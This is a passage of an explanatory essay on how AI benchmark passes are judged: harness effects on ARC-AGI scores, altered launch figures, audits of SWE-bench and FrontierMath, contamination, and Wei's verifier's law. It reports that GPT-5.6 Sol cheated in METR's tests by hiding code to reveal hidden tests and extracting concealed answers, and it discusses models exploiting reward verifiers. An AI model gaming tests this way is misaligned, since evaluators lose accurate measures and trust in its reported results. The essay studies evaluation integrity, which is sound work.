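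Astra's best Standard score, 62.7%, came at the highest reasoning effort and cost $26,098. Its best adapter score, 99.9%, cost $18,817. At medium effort the Standard score fell to 38.6%, while the adapter score was still 98.4%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none. Preserved reasoning can hardly explain that result, because at that setting the model has little reasoning to preserve. Compaction, or some other difference in how the two harnesses handle the conversation, presumably explains part of the gap between the Standard and adapter scores.

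The main argument for the Standard score is that every model gets the same interface, which makes comparisons fair. In the Standard harness, the like-for-like improvement is from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%. Many people instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, and TNW admits that its launch coverage did so. A plain interface also guards against harnesses tailored to the test. Noqta reports that in ARC Prize's own trials, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another with a harness designed for particular public games.

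The argument for the adapter score is that it measures the system people use. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning, runs them that way in its products and sells the same features to any developer. Human testers also remember what they were just thinking, which matters because ARC Prize's testing policy is meant to give people and machines the same procedure. According to Noqta, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rejects harnesses custom-made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that all customers can use. By that standard, the adapter is acceptable. A result from Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, is harder to classify. Its makers report 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 in their own harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%.

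The foundation now reports the two harnesses separately because they "answer different evaluation questions". The adapter score is the relevant one for the prediction that some machine learning system will pass every benchmark, since the system includes its harness. The Standard score is more useful for judging whether Astra is a better model than its rivals. A bet from the spring of 2026 that named the official harness would still have to be settled by the 62.7% score. A budget clause could change the outcome again, because ARC Prize's policy caps each run at $10,000 and both of Astra's best runs cost more.

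Developers can also change the figures they publish. According to TNW, a Fortune journalist compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found five altered numbers. One was the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, which OpenAI gave first as 87.8%, then as 78% and finally as 83%. If the threshold were 85%, the model would pass on the first figure and fail on the other two. OpenAI told Fortune that most results vary by a few points depending on the model version, the harness and the run. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use the term "benchmaxxing" for a company repeating a test under different conditions until the number improves. Some of OpenAI's edits favoured Anthropic, so the changes alone don't prove that OpenAI did this.

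### Scoring a system that cheats

A system can also reach the right result by a forbidden method, and the scoring rule has to cover this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, encountered the problem in June 2026 when it tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes 50% of the time. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested in the same harness.

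The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats those runs:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. That makes sense for measuring whether a model does the task as asked, but it can understate the model's ability, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding the cheating runs is fair only if the model cheats as often on tasks it could have solved as on tasks it could not. Excluding them also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is partly why the confidence interval is very wide.

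Whether a model passes a benchmark can depend on how cheating is counted. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times. It cheats in three runs, and in the other seven it succeeds four times and fails three times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if those runs are left out and 70% if cheating counts as success. With a 50% threshold, it passes under the last two rules but not the first.

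METR's figures differ by much more than this because its tasks are short compared with the horizons it estimates. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. A horizon of 71 hours is extrapolated far beyond the longest of them, so a few disputed runs on the longest tasks can change it greatly.

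METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. Even the lowest figure could be too high, because any run in which Sol cheated undetected would count as a success. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat, so a differently worded test might have given a different figure for the same model. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

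### Audits of three benchmarks

Even a system that does not cheat, run in an agreed harness, can get the wrong score if the test is faulty. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that it had selected in 2024. Each task comes from a problem reported in a public software project. The model receives the report and the code as it was before the problem was fixed, and its own fix must pass hidden tests.

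OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these tasks, which the company chose because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow and rejected working repairs. One test required a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description left out. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, while its tests covered three. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

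The auditors looked only at tasks that a model had often failed, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. If nobody could solve those 82 without knowing the hidden requirements, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best model at the time scored 80.9%, so many of its failures may have come from the tests. The audit could also have missed tests that accept bad repairs, because these are more likely to turn up among tasks that models pass.

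OpenAI then recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated each of them, and after a researcher's final judgment the company classed 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI puts the overall share at about 30%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one task whose instructions specified a single space while the hidden test required two.

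This audit found some tests so weak that incomplete repairs could pass. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Excluding those tasks, 23% to 25% of the benchmark had faults that could make a correct repair fail. If these faults always did so, an honest programmer would score at most 75% to 77%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it probably earned some of its points by guessing, remembering or looking up requirements missing from the instructions.

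Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its index of coding agents in June because models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. With the replacement test, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, which had 73. OpenAI therefore had a stake in the reputation of these tests, although The Decoder attributes the change in ranking to Artificial Analysis's decision, not to the audit.

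Many problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of exceptionally hard mathematics problems, turned out to contain errors. Epoch first had mathematicians recheck a random sample, and reported errors in about 1 in 20 problems. In May 2026, Epoch announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. After people reviewed the flagged problems, the final figure was 42%. According to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 123 and removed 5 of the 300 problems in the first three tiers of difficulty, and corrected 12 and removed 7 of the 50 in the hardest tier.

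The jump from 5% to 42% suggests that errors in a very hard test can stay hidden until AI systems are almost good enough to pass it. Few people can check a problem that takes a specialist several days, and those who do may accept a wrong answer that looks plausible. OpenAI makes a similar point about software, where models can now inspect tests and failed attempts at a scale that used to be impractical.

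### Which passes no longer stand

These audits overturn more claims of failure than of success, because faulty answer keys and overly strict tests mostly lower systems' scores. When Epoch corrected FrontierMath, scores rose for all models and the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. A forecaster who had bet that no system would reach 90% on the original version might have won only because of errors in the benchmark.

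The corrections also make it harder to measure progress, because an old model can score higher on the corrected problems without having become any better at mathematics. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced that the new version showed a significant increase in AI's mathematical capabilities, but only a comparison of old and new models on the same version can show how much better the new models are.

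Claims of success on SWE-bench Pro look weakest. A score of 80% still settles a bet about that version of the test, but it is poor evidence that the model can correctly complete 80% of such tasks. A score well above 84% on SWE-bench Verified is suspicious, like a near-perfect score on a test with a faulty answer key. Low and middling scores are less affected, because a model that solves half of the tasks could have earned all of its points on tasks without faults.

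### How testers detect contamination

Contamination can explain an impossibly high score. OpenAI first suspected it when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company's auditors considered almost impossible. One task required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software, a detail from the project's release notes.

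To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three other models about every task in the benchmark. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, original repair and tests, and 15 turns to draw details from each model. A judge model rated the responses, and for the strongest cases another judge checked that GPT-5's prompts had not revealed the answer. All three models reproduced specifics of some tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced the original repair, including the line numbers, from only a task's identification number.

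This method can prove that a model has seen a task, but a negative result is inconclusive because the questioner may not have found the right prompt. The method also doesn't measure how much the exposure raised the score. Suppose a model has memorised a share *c* of the tasks and can solve a share *q* of the others. Its score is then *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*. If both models have memorised 20% of the tasks, a strong model with *q* = 70% scores 76%, a gain of six points, while a weak model with *q* = 20% scores 36%, a gain of 16. Contamination therefore makes weak models look closer to strong ones than they are.

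Another method is to compare scores on public tasks with scores on private tasks of similar difficulty. ARC Prize does this before it accepts a high score from an outside team. For ARC-AGI-2, whose public and private tasks are closely matched, the two scores may differ by at most three percentage points. A larger advantage on the public tasks would suggest that the team had fitted its system to them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark, had access to 28 of the 48 non-public problems in the hardest tier, and that Epoch withheld the other 20. If OpenAI's models did much better on the 28, that would be a warning sign. But with so few problems, only a large difference can be detected, and chance could explain even a gap between 22 of 28 solved (79%) and 12 of 20 (60%).

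### What private test sets can and cannot prevent

Test tasks can't be kept secret from a company that offers its model only as an online service, because the company has to receive the questions to answer them. ARC Prize therefore has two kinds of private tasks. It sends "semi-private" tasks to the companies' services under agreements that forbid the companies to retain the data. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's competition, these tasks still carry some risk of leakage. Only a few trusted parties have access to the fully private tasks, which the foundation uses to rank competition entries. It also releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year, so that older leaks matter less.

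Keeping a benchmark's problems private makes its faults harder to find. OpenAI could audit the SWE-bench tests because anyone can download them. Epoch has published only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems, so outsiders could not have discovered most of the errors. A private benchmark therefore needs auditors who can see the tasks and have no stake in the scores.

Keeping a test secret also doesn't prevent a model from training on similar material. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, an essay that disputes the claim in its title, points out that a model may have practised on items that require the same patterns of reasoning as the test. Secrecy doesn't expose shortcuts either. An image classifier that relies on grass to recognise cows will also do well on secret photographs if most of the cows in them stand on grass.

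### The October 2026 index

Artificial Analysis moved its general ranking of language models, the Intelligence Index, towards private tests in the autumn of 2026. TNW reports that a September revision added harder tasks and more private test sets, which the company said were meant to prevent gaming. Version 5.0, the October edition, combines nine tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* marks five of them as private, and these five together make up 60% of the index's weight.

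Switching an index from public to private tests matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained values so that anyone can run them. If these models' scores drop after the switch, that could mean, though it would not prove, that their developers had trained them on the public tests. This explanation would fit the fact that a weaker model gains more from memorised answers and so loses more without them.

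But the tests also became harder, and that alone can widen a gap. An open-weight model might solve 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, while a closed model solves 95% and 50%. On an index with 80% easy tasks, they score 76 and 86. If the index changes to 80% hard tasks, they score 34 and 59. The open-weight model falls 42 points and the closed one 27, although neither has seen any of the questions. Version 5.0 does favour hard tasks in places. For example, it uses only 40 hard questions from the 70 in CritPt, a science test.

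The mix of skills may matter too. AA-Omniscience, one of the private tests, contributes 15% of the index and rewards models for recalling facts and for not inventing them. A small model may do badly on it because it has less room to store facts. AA-Briefcase, in which models produce documents over many steps, contributes another 15%. Its score depends partly on comparisons with other models' work, so an open-weight model could lose points there because the other models had improved.

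One way to separate these explanations would be to write new questions by the same method and at the same difficulty as the old public tests, and give them to the same models in the same harness. If the open-weight models scored much lower on the new questions than on the old ones, and the closed models did not, the likely cause would be contamination or narrow tuning. If both groups scored about the same on the new questions as on the old ones, the drop in the index would have come from harder tasks or a different mix of skills. Scores on the 40% of the index that is still public wouldn't settle this. Those tests are mostly new editions too, so a model that had memorised the old editions would also do worse on them. Without the comparison between old and new questions, a lower score on version 5.0 is weak evidence that a developer trained on the test.

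### A checklist for a claimed pass

- Did someone fix the threshold and the test conditions before the result was known?
- Which version of the benchmark did the testers use, and did they run every task?
- Which harness did they use, and do the scores offered for comparison come from the same one?
- Is the score from a single planned run, or is it the best of several runs or settings?
- Who ran the test, and did the developer have access to the tasks or the right to approve the report?
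- How did the testers look for cheating, and what would the score be if they treated those runs differently?
- Has anyone audited the tasks, and is the score higher than an honest solver could reach?
- Were the questions or answers public before the model finished training, and does it do equally well on fresh questions of the same difficulty?

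## Why tasks with a clear score tend to get solved

If a computer can apply a scoring rule, developers can use the rule during training to mark millions of attempts and find out which ones to build on. Jason Wei bases his version of the prediction on this. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), he proposed the "verifier's law", under which the ease of training an AI system to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A verifier is any procedure that decides whether a proposed solution is correct, such as an answer key, a set of software tests or a human judge.

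### Wei's five conditions

Many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A Sudoku puzzle might take an hour to solve and a minute to check. A team of engineers needs years to build a website like Instagram, but any layperson can soon tell whether it works. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as much work to check as to do. Some are harder to check than to do. Anyone can invent a diet in a sentence, but it would take years to find out whether the diet is healthy.

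Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to train on:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good.
- Fast checking: a verdict takes a few seconds.
- Checking at scale: the verifier can mark many solutions at once.
- Low noise: the verdict closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
- Continuous reward: the verifier can rank many solutions to one problem instead of only accepting or rejecting them.

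The first condition fails wherever competent people disagree. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that no deterministic verifier can be perfectly accurate on such tasks. If 70% of readers prefer one ending to a story and 30% prefer another, any fixed verdict will contradict at least 30% of them.

People can improve the other conditions by preparing. A mathematician might need an hour to check an answer to a competition problem, but a computer with an answer key can do it instantly. The ease of checking also depends on what people have discovered. Computers have a shortcut for checking matrix multiplication, although *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), which tested language models as checkers of one another's work, finds none and contrasts the task with Sudoku, where checking is far quicker than solving. To check whether *C* is the product of the matrices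 *A* and *B*, a program can pick a random vector *r* and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. This takes far fewer operations than multiplying the matrices, and a few repetitions will expose almost any error.

The asymmetry also appears in proofs, which have no answer key. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three language models judge each step of their own solutions to open-ended mathematics problems, and compared their verdicts with those of human annotators. The models judged steps correctly more often than they had written correct steps. A model that approved every step would have scored the same on both measures, so the models must have caught some of their own errors.

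### From a score to a training signal

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes this kind of training in detail. The researchers took a language model that had only learned to predict text and trained it on questions in mathematics, programming and logic, without showing it any worked solutions. For each question, the model wrote 16 solutions. A program compared the final answers with a key, or ran the code against tests, and gave each solution a reward. Correct formatting earned a separate reward with the same weight. The example below omits the formatting reward and counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

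The training procedure then compared each reward *r*ᵢ with the others for the same question, using a quantity called the advantage:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The procedure makes the model slightly more likely to write the right solutions and slightly less likely to write the wrong ones. If only one solution is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect. Limits on the size of each adjustment stop a single lucky answer from changing the model too much. The model then attempts new questions, and the process repeats.

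Useful habits, such as checking a calculation, become more common over many questions because they appear more often in right solutions than in wrong ones. This happens even though the verifier never identifies which step of a solution was good. DeepSeek's model, for example, began to write much longer solutions in which it reconsidered earlier steps, although nobody had directly trained it to do so.

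DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these rounds with 32 questions each, which comes to about 5.3 million solutions. Marking them at one minute each would take a person about 44 years of full-time work, which is why Wei requires fast checking at scale. The model's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Taking its most common answer from 16 attempts raised the score to 86.7%.

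DeepSeek made less progress on tasks where answers were slow to check. Tests for software engineering tasks took so long to run that the company did little reinforcement learning on them, and its model R1 was not much better at them than its predecessor. DeepSeek's researchers still expect machines trained this way to surpass people at any task that a verifier can effectively evaluate, "regardless of its complexity for humans".

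They also say their method worked on this model because the model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, so it could produce plausible solutions for the verifier to choose among. Researchers disagree about how far training with a verifier can take a model beyond what it could already do. According to *Cog-DRIFT* (Chen, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), some studies find that this training only makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve given enough tries, while others find that it can teach a model to combine old skills into new ones.

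### When every attempt fails

If the 16 solutions are all wrong or all right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the question.

A model with a 10% chance of solving a question on each independent try has an 81% chance of at least one success in 16 tries. With a 1% chance per try, that falls to 15%, and with 0.1% it falls to 1.6%. At 0.1%, the model learns nothing from about 98 of every 100 sets of 16 tries. According to *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a widely used method called DAPO discards questions without a successful attempt. This saves computing time, but the hardest questions then contribute nothing to training.

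One remedy is to give partial credit. Suppose a solution requires five steps in a row and the model has a 20% chance of getting each one right. It will complete all five in 0.03% of attempts, so only about one group in 200 will contain a full solution. If the verifier also rewards a correct first step, 97% of groups will contain both rewarded and unrewarded attempts. Once the model has mastered the first step, it can start to learn the second. *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems* (2026) does this by splitting hard problems into parts that a program can check separately. However, someone has to know which intermediate steps are useful.

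Another remedy is to start with easier versions of the task. *RLVE* (2025) generates training problems using programs with adjustable difficulty, which can, for example, produce longer lists to sort as a model improves. Chen and colleagues instead rewrote problems that a small model had failed 64 times in a row. In one, the model had to find the largest number of cells in a 9 × 9 board that can be cut along both diagonals without the board falling apart. The easier version listed four possible answers, including the correct one, 21. Other versions gave ten choices or revealed some of the answer's digits.

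With four choices, the model was right 33.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers then trained it to imitate its correct solutions to the easier versions and gave it the original problems again. Training on the four-choice versions raised its success rate from zero to 11.1%, and training on the versions with some digits revealed raised it to 18.9%.

Some of that gain may be recall, because the easier versions had the same answers as the originals. On a separate set of unseen problems, the retrained models did slightly worse than before. If the model knew some answers and guessed the rest, about two thirds of its correct answers to four-option questions were lucky, so it was often imitating bad reasoning. The researchers got better results by mixing the formats and moving each problem to a harder format when the model solved it at least half the time. Averaged over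 six benchmarks, this beat the next-best method by 4.7 percentage points for one model and 3.2 for another. This modest improvement shows that problems that give no signal in one format can still be useful for training in another.

### When the verifier is wrong

Training rewards whatever the verifier accepts, including mistakes. Luv Verma, an engineer who kept a record of his failed training runs, reports one in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. His *What Broke & Why* (2026) treats such failures as a normal part of the work.

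A verifier with a fixed error rate does more harm as the model improves. Suppose it wrongly rejects 2% of right solutions. When the model is right half the time, there is one false rejection for every 50 genuine ones. When the model is right 98% of the time, about half of all rejections are false, so it learns to avoid good solutions almost as often as bad ones. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes this effect in training a small language model. A crude verifier was good enough early on, but small faults could stop progress once the model performed well. The report attributes most plateaus to questions that were too easy or practically impossible, or to a verifier that made a shortcut easier than real reasoning.

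Most tasks from real-world use come without a verifier, and *Veritas* (2026) describes an attempt to have AI agents write verifiers for them. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, the generated verifiers mostly erred by rejecting correct solutions, while the official ones more often accepted wrong solutions. Accepting wrong solutions is usually worse in training, because a model that finds the loophole will use it repeatedly.

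Physical tasks are also harder to score. A program cannot compare a folded shirt with an answer key, so developers may train another model to judge the result from images. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, recommends searching for inputs that such a model wrongly accepts, since training will push the robot towards producing them. It found that nobody in robotics had yet done this.

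### Testing and retrying at run time

A system can also use a verifier after training, while it works on a task. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes how this works for software in his 2026 essay *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. An agent writes tests for the program it has to build. It then writes some code, runs the tests, revises the code in response to any failures and tests it again. It can make poor decisions and still succeed, because later tests expose many of them.

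The benefit of tests grows with the size of the project. Suppose a program has 100 parts and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. Without tests, it would get the whole program right in 0.6% of attempts. If tests caught every mistake and the agent could try each part up to three times, its success rate would rise to 98.8%. If the tests missed one mistake in ten, the rate would be about 59%. These figures assume each try is independent, which is optimistic for an agent that keeps misunderstanding the same instruction.

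Greenblatt estimates that, on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, 50% time horizons are around 20 times longer than on METR's task suite. He had expected a factor of about four, and now thinks one well above 100 is plausible. He put the 50% horizon on such tasks in March 2026 at between a month and several years of human work, for a system whose budget is roughly what a person would cost. He thinks the horizon at 90% reliability is far shorter.

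These numbers are informal estimates, not results from a fixed set of tasks with human baselines. Greenblatt relied on a C compiler that Anthropic's Claude had written almost entirely on its own, some security results, then-unpublished findings from METR and Epoch AI, and projects he had tried with his own harness. Two of his projects were software tasks that he thought would take a person between 3 and 30 years. The agents completed what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, but left bugs, missing features and low-quality code. He had spent an hour or two writing guidance, and sometimes had to tell the agents to keep going. He chose not to name the projects, so nobody else can repeat the test. The essay is good evidence that agents can make progress on very large projects, but the factor of 20 is an expert's guess.

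Greenblatt explains the gap with an addition to Wei's law: easy checking helps both because developers can train on the task and because the system can correct itself as it works. He distinguishes tasks that a system can check for itself from those that only its trainers can check, and believes that this difference matters more than whether the trainers can check the task easily. On an exam question, for example, the trainers have the answer key but the system does not. *Rethinking verifiability* calls such material "privileged information" and notes that without it even the people in charge may be unable to check a solution.

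Repeated testing helps less when a task needs a new idea. Greenblatt also had agents try to improve something in AI research that experts had already optimised. They made a few days' to just over a week's worth of progress, mostly by adjusting details. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which models how much human effort AI-assisted work requires, gives a reason for this: knowing whether an answer is correct does not reveal the correct answer.

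But trial and error sometimes produces new results. Wei's main example is Google's AlphaEvolve, which proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length one. Every valid arrangement has an exact size, so the system could detect even a slight improvement. AlphaEvolve also did not need to learn anything that would carry over to other problems, because the aim was only to find one good arrangement.

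### How a published score attracts effort

Clear scores also influence people. From 1987, major American funders, especially the defence research agency DARPA, steered AI research towards shared data sets, hidden test data and automatic scoring. *Position* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) describes how this made progress easy to compare across laboratories and for funders to understand. A team that raised the best score by two points could publish the result, which gave other teams a new score to beat.

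The computer scientist Benjamin Recht wrote that machine learning "fixates on goals where hill climbing is possible" and ignores the rest. Hill climbing means making small changes and keeping those that raise the score. Thousands of researchers doing this on one benchmark resemble a very large training run, with each team's paper as one attempt.

This pressure does not always speed up a solution. Lotfi and colleagues point out that researchers had tried neural networks for translation by 1997, but older statistical methods led the benchmarks for years. Teams had tuned those methods, so a new approach looked worse even though it had more potential. Neural translation took over only in the mid-2010s, once computing power, data and training methods had improved enough. Benchmark results eventually showed that it was better, but the benchmarks may have delayed the work that made it possible.

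Ease of checking also affects which benchmarks exist. Wei observes that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past decade meet his first four conditions, and that benchmarks that don't meet them would struggle to become popular. A test that requires three experts to spend a day on each answer is too expensive for most laboratories to run on every new model. More funding could make such tests practical. One participant in Epoch AI's discussion of benchmarks argued that if every other benchmark were saturated, the team with the only unsaturated one would have something extremely valuable. Burnham suggested measuring spending on benchmarks as a percentage of AI companies' revenue, which would allow much more expensive tests.

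### Chollet's argument about bought skill

If enough effort can raise almost any score, it is unclear what we can infer about a system from a high score. François Chollet raised this objection in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, arguing that developers can give a system any level of skill at a fixed task, either with enough training data or by building in their own knowledge of the task. A chess program built on its engineers' expertise may beat everyone without being able to learn a new card game. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had.

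François Chollet designed the first ARC-AGI benchmark to make it hard to score well just by training on more data. Each task shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, and an unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule, so memorising old solutions should not help much.

In September 2026 the technology company Cognizant reported that a model with 75 million adjustable values had solved about 76% of the public evaluation tasks in this benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, with two attempts at each. Large language models have thousands of times as many values. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) says that training the model from scratch and running the test took a little over four hours on one graphics processor.

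The model's designers supplied both things Chollet warned about. They built in knowledge by giving each cell its row and column position, and by removing answers that broke a pattern shared by all the examples, such as a fixed ratio between the sizes of the two grids. They expanded the training data with recoloured, rotated, reflected and enlarged copies of the grids, which taught the model that these changes leave the underlying rule intact. The training data also included the example pairs from the evaluation tasks, but not the answers the model had to produce.

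Anyone who attempts a task may study its examples, so using those pairs isn't cheating. But the model trained on the examples from the whole test before answering, whereas a person can look at one unfamiliar task and solve it within minutes. The designers may also have tuned the system to the public tasks. For example, training it to predict four symbols ahead instead of one raised its score on them from about 70% to 76%. The company reported the result itself, and it would fall short of the ARC Prize competition's 85% target on private tasks.

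The same approach solved only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2, a harder version. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes another small system that scored 50.0% on the first version and 8.3% on the second. These drops are consistent with narrow skill but do not prove it, because ARC Prize designed the second version to be harder for AI systems in general, though still fairly easy for people. A better test would match the first version's difficulty but use tasks the systems' designers had never seen.

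Large general models also rely on extra resources. Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, find that recent progress on the benchmark has mostly come either from training specifically for it or from using a large general model with a great deal of computing power for each answer.

Chollet's argument weakens the case that passing a benchmark demonstrates intelligence, but it supports the prediction that systems will pass. If developers can buy skill at any fixed task, then someone willing to spend enough should be able to pass any benchmark. The Cognizant model is a small example, since it did well on puzzles whose designer had tried to stop developers from preparing for them. Its success is evidence that each benchmark will be passed by some system, but almost no evidence about whether one system could pass them all.

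### Does ease of checking explain success?

The record of solved benchmarks is weak evidence for Wei's law. He finds the law easy to believe because most AI benchmarks are easy to check and systems have solved most of them so far. But if researchers publish 95 benchmarks that are easy to check and 5 that are hard to check, and systems pass 80% of each kind, then 76 of the 80 benchmarks passed will be easy to check, although ease of checking made no difference. To support the law, researchers would have to show that systems pass a larger share of the easily checked benchmarks, and there are few of the other kind for comparison. Even a clear difference might arise because laboratories spend more on tasks that have a score.

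Comparisons within a single project are more informative. DeepSeek's model improved greatly in mathematics, where checking was instant, and little in software engineering, where it was slow. This fits the law, but the tasks also differed in other ways. Chen and colleagues came closer to isolating a cause by changing the form of problems while keeping their answers the same. Their experiments show that a usable training signal matters, but the original problems were already easy to verify because each had a known answer. The model lacked occasional successes to learn from, and Wei's five conditions don't include this.

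ARC-AGI-1 also shows that ease of checking is not enough. A computer can compare two grids instantly, yet the benchmark was still unbeaten after five years. Scores can also rise on benchmarks without objective answers. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a language model judges which of two replies is better. R1's score on it rose from 62.1% to 87.6% during the last stage of training, which included rewards from a model of human preferences. The AlpacaEval judge is fast and can compare many replies, but its verdicts are a matter of taste, so the benchmark meets Wei's conditions on speed and scale but not the one on objective truth. DeepSeek used preference rewards for only the final 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training risked teaching R1 to exploit the reward model.

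Language models also learned to write fluent prose long before anyone had a reliable automatic test of good writing. They learned by predicting the next fragment of existing text, a task with a known answer that a computer can score instantly. A model may therefore be able to learn a task that is hard to check by training on one that is easy to check, if the skill carries over. Wei's law doesn't cover such cases if "verifiable" refers only to the task to be learned.

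The evidence supports a weaker version of the law, that a fast and accurate verifier makes training much more effective once a system succeeds at least occasionally. It doesn't show that ease of training is "proportional" to verifiability, and Wei gives no scale for measuring either. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model on the same tasks with the same amount of computing, but giving some copies a slower or less accurate verifier. If the law is right, the gains should shrink steadily as the verifier gets worse. This experiment wouldn't settle Wei's broader claim that AI will solve every task that is easy to verify, because that also requires the tasks to be solvable.

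## Precisely defined tasks that may never be passed

Wei limits his claim to tasks that are possible to solve. Without that limit, a single precisely defined task that no machine learning system will ever do would refute his prediction. Such tasks exist, although only some have been proved impossible, and the evidence for the rest is a long record of failure.

### Deciding whether a program halts

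Some computer programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, which of the two will happen. No program can get this right in every case, and the proof, which goes back to Turing's work of 1936, is short:

1. Suppose that a program *H* always gives the right answer.
2. Use *H* to write another program, *D*. It takes the code of any program, asks *H* whether that program would halt when given its own code, and then does the opposite. If *H* answers "halts", *D* runs forever. If *H* answers "runs forever", *D* stops.
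3. Now run *D* on its own code. Whatever *H* answers about this run, *D* does the opposite, so *H* is wrong. A program that is always right therefore cannot exist.

A trained neural network running on a computer is also a program, so machine learning offers no way around the proof.

A fixed benchmark is much easier than the halting problem, because a system could pass it with a stored answer key. The benchmark's makers also have to know the answers, which limits what they can include. For example, a short program could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop when it finds one. To grade answers on whether that program ever stops, the makers would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742.

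A real counterexample requires the tester to write questions after seeing the system. Suppose a developer hands over a system's complete code. The system always gives the same answer to the same question, and it must reply "halts" or "runs forever" within an hour. The tester uses the code to build *D*, a program that does the opposite of what the system predicts, and asks whether *D* halts. The system will answer incorrectly, so it cannot pass if the threshold is 100%. The proof doesn't rule out a score of 90% on programs drawn from public software projects, or a system that never makes a mistake because it is allowed to answer "don't know".

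### Predicting fair coin flips

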